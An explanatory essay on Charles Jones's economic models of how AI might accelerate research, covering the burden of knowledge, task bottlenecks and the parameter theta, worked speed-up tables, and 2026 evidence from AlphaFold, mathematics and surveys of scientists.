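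To keep breadth constant at 2% growth, the effort needed to learn would have to fall by about 4% every year. AI tutors might improve that fast for a while, but the physiological limits on learning that Jones expected would still apply. An AI collaborator avoids these limits because the researcher does not have to learn what the AI supplies.

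## Why Jones doubts that broader knowledge alone will greatly speed up research

Broad knowledge helps a researcher choose a direction, but as Jones said in the 2026 talk, that choice is often only the beginning of a research project. Someone still has to make the new material, test the drug or collect the data. Even if AI removed every limit that the burden of knowledge places on ideas, research might go only a little faster, because the rest of the work would take as long as before.

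### Research as a set of tasks

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019), an earlier paper Jones co-wrote, models the search for ideas as a set of tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. A project needs all of them, and more of one is a poor substitute for another, so as machines multiply, the output of ideas depends more and more on the tasks left to people. A single wave of automation therefore gives research only a one-time boost. The long-run growth rate rises only if automation continues, for example if machines take over the same fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, which lets a fixed number of researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

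Aghion and colleagues also noted that the burden of knowledge may not restrain an AI that can understand much more of what is known. Fishing out presumably would still restrain it. They wrote that AI might solve a problem with the fishermen, but "it would not change what is in the pond".

In the 2025 paper, Jones asks a narrower question: how much faster can a laboratory or company with a fixed budget improve one outcome, such as survival from a particular cancer? His answer depends on the automation share (the share of research tasks that AI and other machines perform), on how productive the machines are at those tasks, and on the bottleneck parameter, θ (theta). If r is the output of each task, research as a whole produces

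R = (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

and the rate of progress is proportional to R. When θ is 1, this is the ordinary average, and excellence at one task makes up for weakness at another. When θ is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the smallest values. As θ falls further, R approaches the output of the weakest task alone. For two tasks with outputs of 1 and 9, the ordinary average is 5, the harmonic mean is 1.8 and the minimum is 1.

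### How much faster could research go?

In the model, the laboratory divides its budget among the tasks so as to make the most progress. If c is the cost of a unit of output at each task, the lowest possible cost of a unit of R is

(average of c^q)^(1/q), where q = θ/(θ − 1)

Each task's share of spending is proportional to its c^q. The machine share of research spending, s, is therefore also the machines' share of the average inside the brackets. If machines became infinitely productive, their part would vanish and 1 − s would remain. If AI also took over some human tasks and left people only a fraction ρ (rho) of them, ρ(1 − s) would remain. With infinitely capable AI, progress per dollar therefore speeds up by a factor of

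(ρ(1 − s))^(−1/q)

Jones sets s at one third because labor accounts for about two thirds of research spending in US and OECD statistics. With θ at −1, q is one half and the exponent is −2. If AI takes over no human tasks, ρ is 1 and progress becomes 2.25 times as fast. If it takes over 25% of them, progress becomes 4 times as fast, and at 90%, 225 times. Jones defines transformative AI as a tenfold acceleration, which requires AI to take over about half of human tasks.

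No amount of intelligence is enough below that threshold, but above it, the productivity required of the machines falls quickly as AI takes over more tasks. If AI takes over 60% of human tasks, a tenfold acceleration requires machines about 100 times as productive as today's, but at 80% they need to be only about 10 times as productive.

Even 2.25 may be too high, because spending on machines and other non-labor inputs includes microscopes, buildings and materials that AI cannot replace. If AI performs only half of the existing machine tasks, making it infinitely good at them would speed up progress by a factor of 1.44.

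Jones gives a simpler example, with a different result, in his San Francisco Fed talk (Jones 2026, in *AI in Research & Development*). He supposes that a cancer project has a productivity of 1 at every task, and that half the tasks then become infinitely productive. The harmonic mean of 1 and infinity is 2, so the project goes twice as fast. The paper's formula gives 4 for the same case. The results differ because the talk leaves the effort on the remaining tasks unchanged. In the paper, the laboratory stops paying for the tasks that are now free and spends its whole budget on the others. This doubles their output, and the harmonic mean of 2 and infinity is 4.

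The difference grows as AI takes over more tasks. The table applies both assumptions to the paper's starting values, with infinitely capable AI and θ = −1.

| Human tasks that AI takes over | Speed-up if the budget stays where it was | Speed-up if the budget moves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 2 | 4 |
| 50% | 3 | 9 |
| 90% | 15 | 225 |

In the last row, the tasks left to people had received one fifteenth of the budget. Handing the other tasks to AI speeds up research 15 times, and moving all the money to the remaining tasks speeds it up another 15 times. Without moving the money, a tenfold acceleration would require AI to take over 85% of human tasks instead of about half.

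Real laboratories probably fall somewhere in between, and the burden of knowledge is one reason. Jones assumes for simplicity that researchers are equally productive at every task, so when AI takes over data analysis, the people who did it can run experiments instead. Narrow specialists can't easily make that switch. A laboratory can hire different people over time, but they need years of training first.

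### How strong are the bottlenecks?

The results are very sensitive to θ. If θ were −1/2 instead of −1, AI that took over 90% of human tasks would speed up progress 3,375 times, and a tenfold speedup would require taking over only 30%. If θ were −3, taking over 90% would speed up progress 37 times, and a tenfold speedup would require taking over 73%.

Jones's main evidence that θ is close to −1 comes from research teams. In *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention* (2019), Ahmadpoor and Jones developed a way to measure the citation impact of individuals and their teams. If one partner's work typically gets 10 citations and the other's gets 40, an ordinary average predicts 25 for their joint work, while a harmonic mean predicts 16, closer to the weaker partner's record. According to the 2025 paper, estimates of θ were negative in all of the hundreds of fields studied and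 about −1 in the median field.

This evidence is limited because it comes from differences between people, not machines, as Jones notes in a footnote. He argues that the same principles apply, but the evidence could understate or overstate the bottlenecks between tasks. A strong researcher can redo a weak coauthor's work, while no amount of data analysis can replace a missing experiment, so bottlenecks between tasks may be stronger than those between people. But researchers with modest records may also join modest projects, which would make weak partners look more harmful than they are. People also differ far less from one another than a person does from a computer, so the estimate may not hold for very large improvements.

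Jones points out that machines already far outperform people at some tasks. Statistical software can run a regression with a million observations in seconds, which he says would take him a lifetime by hand. Data analysis is a large part of economics, yet he sees no sign that economists now make progress ten times as fast. They still lack the right theories, or data that would settle their questions.

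Jones concedes that progress in economics is hard to measure. Another possible explanation for the example is that software helped a great deal while the problems became harder. Strong bottlenecks could explain slow progress despite better tools, but so could fishing out or a rising burden of knowledge.

His example from biology is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Determining one structure used to take weeks of difficult experiments, and AlphaFold2 can predict one in minutes. But to develop a drug, researchers must also find a compound that disrupts the disease without serious side effects, and test it in cells, animals and people. Jones expects AlphaFold to help with cancer drugs, but not to make their discovery ten times faster.

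Ryan Hill, the first author of the pivot-penalty study, and Carolyn Stein examined what AlphaFold changed. They found that biologists kept their traditional methods and began to study a wider range of proteins, according to Kellogg Insight's *AI's perfection problem* (2026). Drug development had not yet accelerated. This is consistent with Jones's view, but drugs take so long to develop that a tool from 2020 could hardly have transformed the field by 2026 even if bottlenecks were weak.

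New tools can also create new tasks for people, as the wider range of proteins illustrates. Jones credits this point to the economist Bronwyn Hall (2025), who wrote a comment on his paper. In particle physics, computers took over enormous amounts of calculation, but people still perform a large share of the important tasks. In the formula, ρ therefore falls more slowly than a count of the automated tasks would suggest. The added work may still be worthwhile. Biologists study additional proteins because they expect to learn something, and a model that measures progress toward one fixed outcome leaves out what else they learn.

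### A country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has described a future "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of an AI working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei also asked what would limit progress once intelligence was abundant. Jones opens the 2025 paper with that question, so both agree that bottlenecks matter. Jones adds a calculation of what the geniuses would need to be able to do. If θ is −1 and people must still perform more than half of their current research tasks, even an unlimited number of geniuses would not speed up progress tenfold.

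AI might also take over the bottleneck tasks, by operating laboratory robots or inventing instruments that make experiments cheaper. Aghion and colleagues gave an example in which smarter AI speeds up innovation in physical tasks as well as cognitive ones. If nothing else stands in the way, an explosion in machine intelligence then causes an explosion in physical productivity. But they thought other obstacles were likely. For instance, physical laws limit the efficiency of a power plant, however intelligent its designer.

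Some experiments also take a fixed amount of time. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years lasts at least five years, unless researchers, perhaps with AI's help, find an earlier sign that reliably predicts survival.

When an audience member asked whether AI could help overcome bottlenecks, Jones said yes, but added that once people get very good at one task, others become the bottleneck. His model allows AI to take over any share of tasks, including all of them, so it does not rule out the optimists' reply. Jones and the optimists disagree about how soon AI could do most of the work that happens outside a computer.

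AI's broad knowledge could also ease a bottleneck without AI taking over the task. Suppose one in ten candidate compounds works, so that chemists test ten on average for each success. If an AI that draws on many fields picks better candidates and one in two works, they need only two tests. Testing becomes in effect five times as productive, although the tests themselves are unchanged. If testing takes up a third of the budget and θ is −1, the whole project goes about 50% faster. If coming up with candidates takes a tenth of the budget, making that step free speeds up the project by only 23%. Improving the candidates may therefore speed up research more than reducing the cost of producing them. Jones's calculations do not include this effect separately, and he acknowledges that this simplification can lose some insights. Chemists would still have to test the candidates, however well the AI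 chose them.

### Research in 2026

Jones expects the largest gains in fields where nearly all the work is cognitive, such as pure mathematics and software design. In drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large share of the work, he expects modest gains even from superintelligence.

Mathematics in 2026 fits the first prediction. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, on October 18. The result implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. Checking the proof did not become the bottleneck, because a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step,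 followed the next day.

How much this speeds up mathematics depends on the goal. Few tasks may remain for people if the goal is to establish which statements are true. But if mathematicians want to understand why they are true, someone still has to study the proof, and that person faces the same burden of knowledge as before.

Parts of social science may be similar. Roots of Progress' *AI is already 10x-ing academic research. How do we get to 100x?* describes a system built by Yiqing Xu and Leo Yang that repeats the statistical analyses of dozens of published studies. It collects the data and code, makes them compatible and runs the checks, while researchers decide which checks to run. Earlier projects of similar size took the team three to four years. This is a large gain, but it comes from one kind of project done entirely on a computer, so it is little evidence of how much AI would speed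 up studies that require new data.

Across the sciences, gains so far are smaller. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They spent most of that time on more research. If a scientist now does 40 hours' work in 33, research could go about 21% faster, as long as nothing else, such as waiting for an experiment, holds it up.

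In the same survey, about 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones. Jones's model predicts this if AI makes ideas easier to generate but testing stays hard. But the larger backlog doesn't measure how much progress is lost, since many of the additional hypotheses may not be worth testing.

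Scientists also need to check what AI produces. Jones points out that exams reward average performance, while a single mistake can ruin a research project. An AI that gets each step right 98% of the time would complete 50 independent steps without error only about 36% of the time. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT, found that the scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. Of those surveyed, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because it completes research tasks faster. Jones would agree that AI will speed up discovery, but the size of the gain depends on the tasks that AI does not speed up.

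### Smaller accelerations

A tenfold acceleration of the whole economy would be harder still. Jones describes a "double bottleneck" in which slow tasks hold back each research field and slow-moving fields hold back the economy. Faster progress in software does little to improve construction or elder care.

An acceleration much smaller than tenfold could still change people's lives. Jones considers accelerations of 1.2 or 1.5 times much more feasible, and compares productivity growth of 1.8% a year with 2.6%. His formula gives about that increase if AI becomes infinitely good at half of the tasks machines already do and takes over none from people. To sustain it, AI would probably have to keep improving or take over more tasks, because in his model the effect of a single advance on the growth rate fades if research gets harder. Over 150 years, living standards would rise to about 15 times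 today's level with 1.8% growth and about 50 times with 2.6%.
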